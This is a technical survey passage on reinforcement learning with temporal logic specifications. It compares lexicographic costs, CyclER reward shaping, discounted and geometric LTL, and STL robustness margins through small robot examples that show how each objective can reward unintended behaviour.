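Voloshin and colleagues illustrate the case for separating task from cost with a packet that has to travel safely between two computers. On one path, a hacker always reads the packet and passes it on. On the other, a hacker steals it with probability p, and otherwise it arrives unread. If R is the recurring cost after the packet arrives and S is the recurring cost after a theft, the paths have average costs of R and pS + (1 − p)R. Only the second path can be safe, but it is cheaper only if R is greater than S, so the designer would have to make delivery more expensive than theft to favour it.

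### Which cost to minimize

For endless tasks, a total cost is infinite, so the second objective has to be some kind of average. *MDP Optimal Control under Temporal Logic Constraints* (Ding, Smith and colleagues, 2011), a follow-up to their work on maximizing satisfaction probability, takes the average over cycles. Its formulas have the form GF π ∧ ψ, where π is a proposition the designer picks, such as "the robot is uploading data", and ψ is any other LTL formula. Each visit to π completes a cycle. The method assumes that at least one policy satisfies the whole formula with probability 1, and it looks for the policy with the lowest long-run cost per cycle among those that do.

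Ding and colleagues did not use the more familiar average cost per step because, if idling somewhere has a low cost, the policy that minimizes this average may stop visiting π altogether, which makes its cost per cycle infinite. Their algorithm is guaranteed to find an optimal policy only under conditions that they call heavy, and may otherwise return a suboptimal one.

Voloshin and colleagues use cost per step only to choose among policies that tie for the highest probability of satisfying the formula. They minimize J + λg, where J is the expected total cost before a run settles into its final region, g is the average cost per step after that, and λ weights g against J. Their algorithm adds costs to the two-stage method for known environments. It searches for the lowest-cost way to keep satisfying the formula inside each accepting end component, and for the lowest-cost policy among those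 most likely to reach one. It requires a simulator that can sample any action in any state, a known lower bound on the nonzero transition probabilities, and costs that are always positive.

The choice of step costs matters a lot in the delivery robot example. The table gives the long-run averages when every step costs 1, and when a move costs 1 and standing still costs 0.1.

| Cost | Park | Round | Late |
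|---|---|---|---|
| 1 per step, averaged per step | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 per step, averaged per hatch visit | 1 | 2 | 100 |
| Cheaper to stand still, averaged per step | 0.1 | 1 | 0.118 |
| Cheaper to stand still, averaged per hatch visit | 0.1 | 2 | 11.8 |

Park has the lowest cost in every row except the first, where all three tie. Averaging per visit penalizes Late for its delays, but averaging per step rewards it for standing still and ranks Round last. These costs are natural for a robot because they represent time and energy, and both lead it to park.

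A higher step cost for standing still than for moving would rank Round above Park, but would tie it with the shuttle between A and cell 1. In Ding and colleagues' data-gathering example, ψ can require the robot to collect something before each upload, so every cycle includes some work. GF s has no such requirement, and in its lowest-cost cycle the robot stays where it is.

### Costs that count only the worst step

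Adding up costs suits time and energy better than danger, because one very hazardous step may matter more than many mildly risky ones. In *Lexicographic Multi-Objective Stochastic Shortest Path with Mixed Max–Sum Costs*, Zhang, Muhammetkulyyev and colleagues (2025) let the designer rank several costs, each either the sum over the run or the highest cost of any single step. Among policies certain to satisfy a finite-trace formula, they aim to minimize the first cost, then use the second to break ties, and so on.

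A worst-step cost produces ties of its own. Once a robot has entered a cell that costs 30, entering more cells that cost 30 or less does not change its worst-step cost. If the only way to the goal leads through a cell that costs 90, the robot does better by circling forever than by finishing. Zhang and colleagues add the worst step so far to the state, and they prevent the circling with a step limit and a large penalty for not arriving in time.

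One test uses a grid where the robot often slips into a neighbouring cell. Every cell has a cost of 20 except two gateways, which have costs of 90 and 30. With a limit of 200 steps and a penalty of one million, the robot uses the lower-cost gateway. In another test, the robot has to visit several places in order while avoiding a forbidden cell. The first cost is the highest cost of any single step, and the second is the total. The robot again uses the lower-cost gateway.

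The penalty turns the strict priority back into a trade-off. To lower its expected worst step from 90 to 30, the robot would accept an extra failure probability of up to 60 in a million. That is small here, but with a smaller penalty the robot would accept a larger increase for the same improvement. The planner also keeps every action whose value is within a slack ε of the best, and over 200 steps these losses can add up to 200ε.

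### One weighted sum

These methods all work on finite environments. For continuous environments and neural networks, Shah and colleagues replace the two stages by a single sum. The agent maximizes

R(π) + λV(π),

where R is the ordinary discounted reward from the environment and V is the return under eventual discounting, which stands in for satisfaction probability. If λ is large enough, the policy that maximizes the sum also maximizes V, and R only chooses among policies that tie on V. Shah and colleagues prove that this holds whenever

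λ > (R_max − R_min) / (ε(1 − γ)).

R_max and R_min are the highest and lowest rewards in a single step, and γ is the discount factor for these rewards. The best V exceeds the V of every policy outside the tied set by at least ε. The proof compares the most a policy can gain in ordinary reward by leaving the tied set, (R_max − R_min)/(1 − γ), with the least it must lose, λε.

Suppose rewards lie between 0 and 1 and both discounts are 0.99. As before, the certain cycle has V = 100 and the 99 per cent gamble has V = 99. If these are the only two options, the gap is 1 and any λ above 100 is enough. If the gamble instead fails once in a million runs, the gap is 0.0001 and λ has to exceed a million.

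The theorem assumes that the gap isn't zero. This is true if there are finitely many policies, but Shah and colleagues train policies that choose actions at random. A policy that takes the 99 per cent gamble with probability η and the certain cycle otherwise has V = 100 − η. As η shrinks, policies outside the tied set get arbitrarily close to the best V, so the gap is zero. The conclusion still holds in this example because the gain in R and the loss in V are proportional to η, so a λ that rules out the pure gamble also rules out every mixture. Shah and colleagues note that the assumption is sufficient but not necessary, and leave open exactly when it holds.

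The gap is usually unknown, so λ is treated as a setting to tune. The designer then has to check after training whether the lexicographic order holds, by measuring whether the agent still does the task.

### Rewarding progress along accepting cycles

V gives no reward until the automaton reaches an accepting state. Ordinary rewards arrive much sooner, so a learner may collect those without satisfying the formula. Shah and colleagues propose Cycle Experience Replay (CyclER), which spreads the reward from V over the steps that lead to acceptance.

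Before training, CyclER lists the minimal accepting cycles of the automaton and the minimal paths from its initial state to an accepting state. Each transition in a cycle or path c is worth 1/|c|, where |c| is the number of transitions in c. The agent can earn the reward for each transition only once between visits to an accepting state, so it can't collect reward forever by going round a loop that never accepts. When the agent reaches an accepting state or the episode ends, CyclER computes the total reward that the steps since the last accepting visit would have earned under each listed cycle. It then rewards the agent according to the cycle with the highest total.

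In the paper's example, the agent has to visit red, green and yellow regions repeatedly while avoiding blue. The automaton has three minimal paths to acceptance, and the agent has so far visited red and then green.

| Path to acceptance | Credit for red and green |
|---|---|
| All three colours at once | 0 |
| Red, then yellow and green together | 1/2 |
| Red, then green, then yellow | 1/3 + 1/3 = 2/3 |

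CyclER picks the last path and pays 2/3, where the unshaped reward would pay nothing.

Over an infinite run, this shaping doesn't favour short cycles, because each completed lap earns 1 in total, whatever its length. For GF s, Park completes a lap with one transition worth 1, and Round with two worth 1/2 each. Late uses the same two transitions as Round and earns nothing while waiting. All three keep the same return as before, so shaping doesn't break the tie.

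During training, however, the shaping favours thin behaviour in two ways. In an episode of fixed length, Park completes twice as many laps as Round, just as it does under the unshaped reward. The credit for partial progress also favours paths with few transitions. An agent that visits only red, the first and easiest part of the task, earns 1/2 of the credit for a lap, because CyclER credits it with the path through yellow and green together, which no agent can complete. Going on to green adds only 1/6, and yellow then adds 1/3. The total can't reach 1 without an accepting visit, so this doesn't change which policy is best in the long run, but it may matter in an episode with time for only one or two laps.

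### What CyclER achieved

Shah and colleagues tested CyclER in three continuous environments that also offer a reward unrelated to the formula. In FlatWorld, the agent visits the three colours and can collect bonuses from small purple regions. In ZonesEnv, a simulated robot visits four coloured regions and loses reward in hazard areas. In ButtonsEnv, the agent has to keep pressing two buttons while avoiding moving obstacles, and can collect bonuses in scattered regions. In ZonesEnv and ButtonsEnv, CyclER also rewards the agent for getting closer to the next target.

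The table shows the average number of accepting visits and average environment reward per run for the best policies found in training. The unshaped method rewards only accepting visits.

| Method | FlatWorld | ZonesEnv | ButtonsEnv |
|---|---|---|---|
| CyclER | 2.0 visits, 45.3 | 1.8 visits, −27.8 | 2.6 visits, 30.4 |
| Unshaped | 0.0 visits, 103.4 | 0.0 visits, −3.8 | 0.0 visits, 118.8 |
| Unshaped, formula only | 0.8 visits, 30.8 | 0.0 visits, −2.7 | 0.6 visits, 13.2 |

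Without shaping, the agent collects more than twice as much environment reward as CyclER in FlatWorld and nearly four times as much in ButtonsEnv, but it never completes the task. Removing the environment reward helps only a little, because acceptance is also hard to reach by chance. Two other methods, which score how close a trace comes to satisfying the formula, make no accepting visits in either of the robot environments.

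A second test, in FlatWorld, bears more directly on the tie. An agent trained with CyclER on the formula alone made 2.2 accepting visits and collected 27.4 in bonuses. With the bonuses included in training, it made 2.0 visits and collected 45.3. The drop in visits is smaller than the spread between runs, and the formula does not rank 2.2 visits above 2.0. The second objective broke the tie without weakening the task, because the agent kept touring the colours and made detours for bonuses on the way.

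With the weight λ at 100 and 200, the agents averaged no accepting visits and collected bonuses of 62.7 and 69.6. At 300 and 400, they made about two visits and collected 37.2 and 34.3. According to the bound on λ, 100 should have been enough, because a single lap is then worth more than the 25 to 35 points of bonus an agent gives up to do the task. The agents at low λ seem to have got stuck during training, which the theorem doesn't cover. So a designer may need a weight well above what the theory requires, and can find it only by trial.

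Shah and colleagues also note that for a formula such as FG x, whose automaton has few transitions, CyclER rewards the agent no more often than the unshaped reward does unless the designer also supplies a measure of closeness to x. They add that listing every cycle could require a lot of computation for complex formulas.

All three tasks require the agent to visit several different places before the automaton accepts, so the number of accepting visits is a fair measure of the work done. None of them resembles GF s, where visiting one place is enough, so the results don't show what CyclER would do there.

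### When there is no best policy

Suppose a robot earns 1 for every step it spends at its charging dock. The formula also requires it to run an errand infinitely often, and each errand takes two unpaid steps. If the robot runs one errand after every N paid steps, its average pay per step is

N/(N + 2).

This is 0.83 for N = 10, 0.98 for N = 100 and 0.998 for N = 1,000. The value always rises with N, so no N is best. In the limit, the robot never leaves the dock and gets exactly 1, but this breaks the formula.

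This example adapts one by Kazemi and colleagues, in which a policy with ever longer waits avoids the problem. If the robot waits one rewarded step before the first errand, two before the second, and so on, then after 100 errands it has had 5,050 rewarded steps and 200 unrewarded ones, an average reward of 0.96. The average tends to 1 and the errands never stop, so this policy is optimal for both objectives. But the growing waits need unlimited memory. A robot with finite memory that satisfies the formula with certainty spends some fixed share of its time on errands and loses that share of the reward.

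Choosing at random doesn't help either, as in the earlier two-loop example. If the robot leaves the dock with probability η at each step, its average reward is (1 − η)/(1 + η), which rises towards 1 as η shrinks to 0. Increasing the weight λ in Shah and colleagues' sum also makes no difference. V is the same for every finite N, so postponing the errand still increases the reward.

Shah and colleagues discuss another case with no optimum, in which policies come ever closer to the highest V without reaching it. With a large λ, maximizing the sum then means accepting a lower ordinary reward for even tiny gains in V. The reward could in principle change a great deal as V approaches its limit, though they report that in practice it usually doesn't.

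Measuring cost per cycle, as Ding and colleagues do, prevents this kind of delay when the errand itself marks the end of a cycle, because each extra step at the dock adds to the cycle's cost. But the problem returns if the formula contains a second recurring duty. Suppose a cycle ends whenever the robot is at hatch A, every step costs 1, and the formula also requires the robot to visit C infinitely often. A trip from A to C and back takes eight steps. If the robot stays at A for N steps between trips, its average cost per cycle is (N + 8)/(N + 1), which is 1.64 for N = 10 and 1.07 for N = 100. The robot therefore minimizes its average cost by visiting C ever more rarely.

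### Settling for nearly the best

Since no finite-memory policy is optimal, Kazemi and colleagues aim for one within a chosen ε of the limit. They add a single bit to the product MDP. While the bit is 0, the agent receives its ordinary reward, and at each step the bit switches to 1 with a small probability β. While the bit is 1, the agent receives a penalty at every step, large enough that even the best step is worse than any step with the bit at 0. An accepting transition resets the bit to 0. Because β is small, the agent spends most of its time collecting ordinary reward and only occasionally has to make progress on the formula.

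The agent can also reset the automaton or switch off the alarm without doing the work, but either action incurs a further penalty. These actions let the agent get from any state of the enlarged environment to any other, which the learning algorithm requires. For every ε, if β is small enough and the reset penalty is large enough for that β, every policy that depends only on the current state of the enlarged product and maximizes the average of these rewards satisfies the formula with the highest probability. Its ordinary reward is also within ε of the best attainable. Letting β fall towards 0 over time turns such a policy into an optimal one with unlimited memory.

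The guarantee holds for absolute liveness formulas such as F a in finite environments where the agent can get from every state to every other. It does not cover a rule such as "never enter the stairwell". Kazemi and colleagues extend it to environments that also have some states the agent eventually leaves for good, but only for a narrower class of formulas that includes GF a.

They tested the construction on seven small problems with 2 to 28 states. The learned policies satisfied the formula with probability 1 in all seven, and in most of them the average reward was almost exactly the best possible. Training took two seconds or less, with settings tuned by hand. On the two-state problem behind the dock example, the agent's average reward was 0.999, against a limit of 1. (The default β of 0.05 would trigger an errand about every 20 paid steps and give only about 0.91, so the figure presumably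 reflects a smaller β or one that falls over time.)

An average of 0.999 corresponds to one errand in about 2,000 paid steps. This policy scores very well on both criteria, but a designer who wanted the errand done regularly would probably consider it neglect. To get within ε of the limit, N has to be at least 2/ε − 2, which is 18 for ε = 0.1, 198 for ε = 0.01 and 1,998 for ε = 0.001. A smaller ε makes the optimization more precise, but it also makes the robot do its job less often.

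## How do discounted temporal logics grade satisfaction?

Discounted temporal logics give a formula a value between 0 and 1 on each trace. The longer the trace takes to do what the formula requires, the lower the value. The methods above instead keep the yes-or-no formula and add a second criterion.

Almagor, Boker and Kupferman (2014) developed the best-known version in *Discounting in LTL*. Their motivating formula, like the arbiter's specification, requires every request to get a response eventually, so fast and slow systems both satisfy it. A deadline of ten steps would separate some of them, but it would treat a response after one step the same as one after ten, and a response after eleven steps the same as none. Discounting instead lowers the value gradually as the response is delayed.

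### How the value is defined

A proposition has the value 1 if it is true now and 0 if it is false. The value of "not φ" is 1 minus the value of φ. "φ or ψ" takes the larger of the two values, and "φ and ψ" takes the smaller. The discounted until operator looks for the best step i at which ψ could hold:

value of φ U_λ ψ = sup over i of min{ λⁱ · (value of ψ at step i), min over j < i of λʲ · (value of φ at step j) }.

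F_λ and G_λ are abbreviations, as in ordinary LTL. The value of F_λ φ is the maximum, over all steps i, of λⁱ times the value of φ at step i. The value of G_λ φ is 1 minus the value of F_λ ¬φ.

The value is a maximum and not a sum, so satisfying F_λ p a second time adds nothing.

*Policy Synthesis and Reinforcement Learning for Discounted LTL* (2023), by Alur, Bastani and colleagues, adapts the logic to reinforcement learning. It defines a policy's value as the expected value of the formula over the policy's runs, whereas Almagor and colleagues grade a system by its worst run. Almagor and colleagues' 2014 logic accepts any discounting function that strictly decreases towards 0, such as 1/(i + 1), and keeps the ordinary operators alongside the discounted ones. The 2023 variant allows only powers of a λ below 1 and discounts every temporal operator, including X, so it cannot require that something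 happens eventually, however late.

The table gives the value of four common patterns.

| Formula | Value | What n and m stand for |
|---|---|---|
| F_λ p | λⁿ | n: first step at which p holds |
| G_λ p | 1 − λⁿ | n: first step at which p fails |
| F_λ₁ G_λ₂ p | largest λ₁ⁿ(1 − λ₂ᵐ) over all unbroken stretches of p | n: start of the stretch, m: its length |
| G_λ₁ F_λ₂ p | 1 − largest λ₁ⁿ(1 − λ₂ᵐ) over all gaps without p | n: start of the gap, m: its length |

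With λ = 0.99, reaching p scores 0.90 after 10 steps and 0.37 after 100. A prohibition scores 0.10 if the agent breaks it at step 10 and 0.63 if the agent breaks it at step 100. In the nested formulas, λ₁ sets how much less a stretch or gap matters when it starts later, and λ₂ sets how much its length matters.

Jackermeier and Abate note that for F a alone, maximizing the grade is the same as maximizing the discounted reward. The parcel robot has already tried that reward, so with a discount factor of 0.99 it still takes the short, unreliable route.

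### Park, Round and Late get grades

Take GF s with both discounts at 0.99, and count from each robot's first hatch visit. Park is at a hatch at every step, so there are no gaps and its grade is 1. Round's first gap starts at step 1 and lasts one step, which gives

1 − 0.99 · (1 − 0.99) = 0.9901.

Round's later gaps are just as long but count for less, so they don't change the grade. Late's first gap also starts at step 1 but lasts 99 steps, so its grade is 1 − 0.99 · (1 − 0.99⁹⁹), or about 0.376.

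The grade penalizes lateness heavily and still puts Park first. Park's lead over Round is much smaller than under discounted reward, which gave Park about twice Round's return. The lead disappears if we count from step 0, when all the robots are in cell 1. Each robot then starts with a gap of at least one step, which is the worst gap for both Park and Round, so both get exactly 0.99. Late gets 0.366.

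Alur and colleagues describe λ₁ in this formula as a preference for more occurrences of p. That is only loosely true, because a single gap determines the grade. A robot that leaves its hatch for one step at the beginning and then parks forever gets 0.9901, the same grade as Round.

Discounting the outer operator also creates a problem that neither Park nor Late has. Let **Quit** be a policy that parks at hatch A for 500 steps, then moves into the corridor and never serves a room again. It violates GF s with certainty. But its endless gap in service starts at step 500, where λ₁ⁿ is only 0.0066, so its grade is 0.9934. That is higher than Round's grade, although Round satisfies the formula. Any policy that parks for at least 460 steps before it permanently stops serving rooms also outranks Round.

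The logic of Almagor and colleagues can avoid this by discounting F and leaving G as it is.

| Policy | Both operators discounted | Only F discounted |
|---|---|---|
| Park | 1 | 1 |
| Round | 0.9901 | 0.99 |
| Late | 0.376 | 0.370 |
| Quit | 0.9934 | 0 |

With an ordinary G, every gap counts in full, whenever it starts. The random version of Late eventually makes waits of every length, so its grade is 0 with probability 1, even though it satisfies GF s and its average wait is about the same as Late's. The grade is positive only if the waits have some fixed limit. Almagor and colleagues point out that no LTL formula can express this condition, because the limit can be any number.

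Grades also make the robot less willing to gamble than discounted reward does. In the earlier choice between a cycle that is certain to accept every two steps and a risky door with a parking place behind it, an agent maximizing discounted reward with a discount factor of 0.99 took the door if its chance of success was above 50.25 per cent. With both operators discounted, counting from the first accepting visit, the chance has to be above 99.01 per cent. If the certain cycle takes 100 steps, however, a chance of 37.6 per cent is enough, so the robot would still risk never serving a hatch again to avoid long waits.

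### A contradiction worth one half

No trace satisfies the LTL formula "always p, and eventually not p", so all policies tie with satisfaction probability 0. Alur and colleagues use its discounted form, G_λ p ∧ F_λ not-p, to show how the grades of competing goals interact.

Suppose the agent keeps p true for k steps and then makes it false. The first half of the formula is worth 1 − λᵏ and the second half is worth λᵏ. The conjunction takes the smaller:

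min(1 − λᵏ, λᵏ).

If the agent drops p at once, the first half is 0. If it never drops p, the second half is 0. The best k makes the two halves as equal as possible, so it is close to log 0.5 / log λ. For λ = 0.99 this is 68.97. An agent that holds p for 69 steps and then drops it gets a grade of 0.4998.

Because "and" takes the minimum of two values, the contradiction "always p, and eventually not p" can score above 0. By definition, F_λ not-p has the value 1 − x whenever G_λ p has the value x, so the conjunction is worth min(x, 1 − x). This is always 0 if x can only be 0 or 1, but it can be as high as 0.5 if x can lie in between. Raising the higher value doesn't raise the minimum, so the agent gives up some of it to raise the lower one. For the same reason, "always p, or eventually not p", which every trace satisfies in LTL, can fall to about 0.5.

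A grade of 0.5 is therefore hard to interpret. A robot that delivers a parcel at step 69 gets the same 0.4998 for F_λ delivered, even though it did everything the formula requires. The problem is worse if the designer discounts G but keeps an ordinary F, because the contradiction then gets a grade of 1 − λᵏ, which approaches 1 as the agent keeps p true for longer.

The same effect occurs with formulas that can be satisfied. Suppose the robot has to deliver a parcel and must never touch a wet patch of floor: F_λ delivered ∧ G_λ dry. A dry route takes 80 steps and satisfies the LTL version with certainty. Its grade is 0.99⁸⁰, about 0.447. The robot can also wait on dry floor until step 68, cross the wet patch in one step, and deliver at step 69. The delivery half then scores 0.4998 and the dry half 0.4951, so the grade is the smaller of the two, about 0.495. A robot that maximizes the grade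 therefore waits and then breaks the rule, even though it could obey the rule and still deliver.

At λ = 0.99, a dry route of 70 steps or more scores lower than the wet route. At λ = 0.999, the 80-step dry route scores 0.92 and beats the wet route, but a 700-step dry route would still score lower. Satisfaction probability always favours the dry route, since the wet route has probability 0.

### How much the agent has to remember

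For ordinary LTL, an optimal policy needs only finite memory. The 69-step example shows that discounting can require more memory than the formula suggests, because the agent has to count how long it has held p, up to 693 at λ = 0.999. Alur and colleagues prove that finite memory is still enough if all the operators share one discount.

With different discounts, no finite memory may be enough. Their example has three states in a row. The agent waits in the first until chance moves it on. It can then stay in the second, where p₁ holds, for as long as it likes, before moving for good to the third, where p₂ holds. The formula is F_λ₁ G_λ₂ p₁ ∧ F_λ₂ p₂, with λ₁ smaller than λ₂. If the agent waits k₀ steps in the first state and stays k₁ steps in the second, the grade is

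min( λ₁^k₀ (1 − λ₂^k₁), λ₂^(k₀ + k₁) ).

Because λ₁ is smaller, a long initial wait reduces the left side more than the right. To balance them, the agent has to stay longer in the second state. With λ₁ = 0.9 and λ₂ = 0.99, the best stay is 127 steps if the wait was 10 steps, and 475 if it was 50. The wait can be any length, so the agent would need a counter with no upper limit.

A robot delayed at the start stays longer in the next room, which a designer would hardly want. This behaviour comes from balancing two numbers that fall at different rates.

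### What becomes learnable

The main technical advantage of discounting is that it greatly reduces the influence of rare events, as it does with discounted reward. In the earlier task of staying in a good state forever, LTL gives a score of 1 to the action that never leaves the state and 0 to the one that occasionally does. If the second action leaves with probability one in a million at each step, G_λ with λ = 0.99 gives them 1 and about 0.9999, so a learner that can't tell the actions apart loses only about 0.0001 by choosing the wrong one.

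Alur and colleagues use this to prove that discounted LTL is PAC learnable without any knowledge of the transition probabilities, which is impossible for ordinary LTL. After T steps, nothing that happens later can change the grade by more than λ_maxᵀ, where λ_max is the largest discount in the formula. To keep this below ε, it is enough that

T ≥ log ε / log λ_max.

For ε = 0.05 and λ_max = 0.99, T is 299. The learner treats the task as an episode of T steps, includes the full history of labels in the state, and receives the formula's value as a reward at the end. Existing algorithms can then find a nearly optimal policy.

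The proof guarantees a limit on the number of mistakes that depends only on the sizes of the environment and the formula and on the chosen tolerances. It doesn't guarantee that the limit is practical. The number of possible label histories can double with every step, and 299 doublings are far beyond any computer. Alur and colleagues' definition of PAC learning doesn't require a polynomial bound either, whereas the impossibility theorem of Yang and colleagues concerns polynomial bounds. (The examples in its proof also rule out any other bound that ignores the transition probabilities.)

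*Reinforcement Learning with LTL and ω-Regular Objectives* proves a weaker guarantee for ordinary LTL, which is that it can be learned "in the limit". After translating the formula into average reward, the learner solves a series of discounted problems. In round k it uses the discount factor 1 − 1/k, a tolerance of 1/k and a failure probability of 1/k². These probabilities have a finite sum, so with probability 1 only finitely many rounds fail. The learner eventually produces only optimal policies, but an observer can't tell when it has reached that point.

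### From grades to reward machines

When all the operators share one discount λ, a designer can convert the grade into ordinary rewards. Alur and colleagues construct a reward machine whose discounted sum of rewards equals the formula's grade on every trace.

For F_λ p, the machine gives a reward of 0 until p occurs and 1 − λ at every step from then on. If p first occurs at step n, the discounted total is λⁿ. To negate a formula, the construction replaces each reward c with (1 − λ) − c. The machine for G_λ p therefore gives 1 − λ at every step until p fails and 0 from then on, so if p first fails at step n, the total is 1 − λⁿ.

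A disjunction is harder because its value is the larger of two totals that are still growing. The construction runs both machines and tracks how far one total is ahead of the other. From step n onwards, neither machine can add more than λⁿ to its total, so the construction drops a machine once it trails by that much, because it can no longer overtake the other. F_λ applied to a larger formula works like a disjunction over all starting steps, and the same rule removes the copies that have fallen too far behind. The resulting machine is always finite, but it can be large. For the contradiction at λ = 0.99, it has to count to 69 before it can drop one side.

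Standard algorithms for discounted reward can then learn the policy, and the machine's state provides all the memory the policy needs. With several different discounts, no such machine exists in general, because it would give every formula an optimal policy with finite memory, and the three-state example shows that some formulas have none.

### What remains open

In 2023, Alur and colleagues left open whether any algorithm can compute an optimal policy for discounted LTL with different discounts when the transition probabilities are known. No answer seems to have appeared since. Their T-step construction gets within any chosen ε of the optimum, so the open question concerns exact optimality.

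A similar gap exists for systems without probabilities. Almagor and colleagues showed how to decide whether every run of a system reaches a given grade v. An eventuality can reach v only while λⁱ is above v, so the algorithm looks a limited number of steps ahead and then treats the rest as ordinary LTL. With exponential discounts, this problem is no harder than checking LTL. In the longer account, *Formally Reasoning About Quality*, Almagor, Boker and Kupferman (2016) say that a way to find the system's exact grade is elusive, but they show how to approximate the grade to any accuracy.

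A designer might want a grade that averages two formulas, so that a good score on one makes up for a poor score on the other, which taking the minimum never allows. Almagor and colleagues prove that adding an average operator makes it undecidable whether a formula exceeds a given value on every trace, even with a single discounting function. The resulting logic can simulate a computer program with two counters, and no algorithm can decide whether such programs halt.

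### Operators that expire at random

Littman and colleagues pursue a similar goal in geometric LTL by giving each operator a random time limit. At every step, the operator expires with probability 1 − λ. F p succeeds if p occurs before the operator expires, and G p succeeds if p holds until then. Every run still ends in success or failure, and the agent maximizes the probability of success.

For a single operator, this gives the same values as discounted LTL. If p first occurs at step n, F p is still active with probability λⁿ. If p first fails at step n, G p has already expired with probability 1 − λⁿ.

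To train an agent, Littman and colleagues convert the formula into a small MDP with an accepting and a rejecting state, run it alongside the environment, and give the agent a reward of 1 for reaching the accepting state. In one example, the formula requires the agent to avoid blue cells until it reaches a red one, then reach a green one. Combining this formula with a 25-cell grid produces an MDP with 98 states. The optimal agent walks around a blue wall to get to red, then goes straight through the wall to green, because the prohibition no longer applies.

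Here, by contrast, each half of a conjunction has its own machine with its own random expiry, so the probabilities multiply. For "always p, and eventually not p", an agent that holds p for k steps succeeds with probability λᵏ(1 − λᵏ). The best k is again about 69 at λ = 0.99, but the maximum probability is 0.25. The agent can satisfy this contradictory formula because G ("always") can expire before p becomes false while F ("eventually") is still running. If both operators shared one random time limit, the probability would be 0.

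Nested operators are the logic's weak point. Alur and colleagues object that their meaning is unclear but give no example. GF s shows how the problem can arise. Informally, it means that at every step within one random time limit, s occurs within another. This doesn't specify whether each step starts a new limit for F. In the construction of Littman and colleagues, only one copy of F runs at a time, and it restarts when s occurs. That copy survives Late's 99 steps in the corridor with probability 0.99⁹⁹, or about 0.37. If each step started its own copy, all 99 would have to survive, and the probability would be practically zero.

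Even with the construction fixed, the results are odd. If F and G each expire with probability 0.01 per step, then, counting from the first hatch visit, Park succeeds with probability 1, Round with 0.667 and Late with 0.503. A robot that stays in the corridor forever succeeds with probability 0.497, almost the same as Late, because at each step F is about as likely to expire, which means failure, as G is, which means success.

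Making G expire less often lowers the idle robot's probability of success, but it lowers Round's more. If G expires once in 10,000 steps on average, the idle robot succeeds with probability 0.01 and Round with probability 0.02. Round risks failure every time it crosses a corridor cell, and these risks add up over the longer time limit. Discounted LTL counts only the worst gap, so it gives Round 0.990 with the same two rates. Both logics give Park a perfect score.

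## What changes when satisfaction is measured as a margin?

Discounted logics score a trace by how long it takes to satisfy the formula. Other logics score it by how far it is from violating the formula. These margin-based logics need quantities that vary by degree, such as distance or speed, because a label that is only true or false has no useful margin.

*Robustness of Temporal Logic Specifications for Continuous-Time Signals* (Fainekos and Pappas, 2009) compares two signals that satisfy the same rule: whenever the value drops to −10, it must rise to 10 within 2 time units. One signal barely satisfies the rule and fails it when a little random noise is added. The paper defines a signal's robustness degree as the size of the disturbance it can tolerate before there is a change in whether it satisfies the formula. The degree is positive if the signal satisfies the formula and negative if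 it violates it.

### Computing the margin

Finding the degree directly means searching through all the signals with the opposite verdict. A simpler method builds a number from the parts of the formula. Donzé and Maler (2010), in *Robust Satisfaction of Temporal Logic over Real-Valued Signals*, define it for signal temporal logic (STL), in which the basic statements are inequalities f(x) ≥ 0 and the temporal operators can have time limits. The robustness value follows these rules:

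- The value of f(x) ≥ 0 is f(x) at the current moment.
- The value of "not φ" is minus the value of φ.
- "And" takes the smaller value and "or" the larger, as in discounted LTL.
- F φ takes the largest value φ reaches in the time window, and G φ takes the smallest.
- φ U ψ picks the best moment for ψ. The value at each moment is the smaller of ψ's value then and φ's lowest value before it.

Suppose the formula is "eventually x is at least 1" and x takes the values 0, 0.4, 1.1 and 0.7 along a trace. Subtracting 1 gives −1, −0.6, 0.1 and −0.3, and the margin is the largest of these, 0.1. A trace that peaks at 5 has a margin of 4, and one that peaks at 0.9 has a margin of −0.1.

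A positive value means that the trace satisfies the formula, and a negative value means that it doesn't. Donzé and Maler also show that if the value has magnitude r, every signal whose measured quantities stay within r of the original at every moment gets the same verdict. Fainekos and Pappas prove that a value computed this way is never greater than a satisfying signal's true tolerance, though it can be smaller. For example, "x is at least 1, or x is at most 1" is always true, so no noise can make it false, but at x = 1 its computed value is 0.

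The margin shows a learner how close a failed trace came to satisfying the formula, which a yes-or-no verdict does not. Traces that peak at 0.2 and 0.9 both fail to reach a threshold of 1, but their margins are −0.8 and −0.1. *Temporal Logic Resilience for Continuous-time Systems* (2026) proves that if the functions in the inequalities change at a limited rate, so does the margin, which it calls the robustness value. A small change in the signal therefore can't make the margin jump, though it can flip a verdict from 0 to 1.

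### Overshooting

The formula "eventually x is at least 1" is satisfied whether x peaks at 1.1 or at 5, but the margin is 0.1 in the first case and 4 in the second. A learner that maximizes the margin is therefore rewarded for making x as large as possible. This gives useful protection against noise if x is the distance from a cliff, but if x is the position of a cart that should stop at a platform, it makes the cart drive past the platform.

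An upper limit on x removes the incentive to make x as large as possible. "Eventually x is between 1 and 2" has a margin of min(x − 1, 2 − x), which is highest at x = 1.5. The learner now aims for 1.5, although the designer may have had no reason to prefer it to 1.2.

Maximizing the average margin can also select a policy that usually fails. Suppose one policy always peaks at 1.1, and another peaks at 5 with probability 0.3 and otherwise stays at 0, where the margin is −1. The average margin is 0.1 for the first policy and 0.3 · 4 − 0.7 · 1 = 0.5 for the second. A learner that maximizes the average chooses the second policy whenever that policy's chance of success is above 22 per cent. Gómez Ruiz, Dang and Donzé (2026), in *On Tackling Complex Tasks with Reward Machines and Signal Temporal Logics*, cite earlier work that treats maximizing satisfaction probability and maximizing expected robustness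 as separate problems.

Measuring satisfaction as a margin also rewards vacuous satisfaction, where a signal satisfies an implication by never triggering it. The rule of Fainekos and Pappas means "at every moment, either x is above −10, or x reaches 10 within 2 time units", and the margin of an "or" is the larger of its two parts' margins. A signal that dips to −12 and climbs back to 12 in time has a margin of at most 2. A signal that stays at 0 never triggers the rule and has a margin of 10, and one that stays at 50 has a margin of 60. All three signals satisfy the rule, so a yes-or-no verdict would not distinguish them.

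### Only the worst moment counts

G takes the smallest margin over time, so only the tightest point in the trace affects the score. Suppose a robot must always stay at least 1 metre from the walls, and its only route leads through a doorway where it can get no more than 1.2 metres of clearance, so its best possible margin is 0.2. A robot that keeps 3 metres away everywhere else scores 0.2, and so does one that stays 1.2 metres from a wall for the whole trip.

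F has the same limitation, since its robustness depends only on the best moment in the window. Donzé and Maler draw three signals that satisfy "x becomes positive within the time window" with equal robustness because they reach the same peak. One is positive for much of the window, one has a short spike, and one becomes positive just before the deadline. To distinguish them, Donzé and Maler add time robustness, which measures how far events can shift in time before the formula's truth value changes. It is low for the spike and for the signal that almost misses the deadline.

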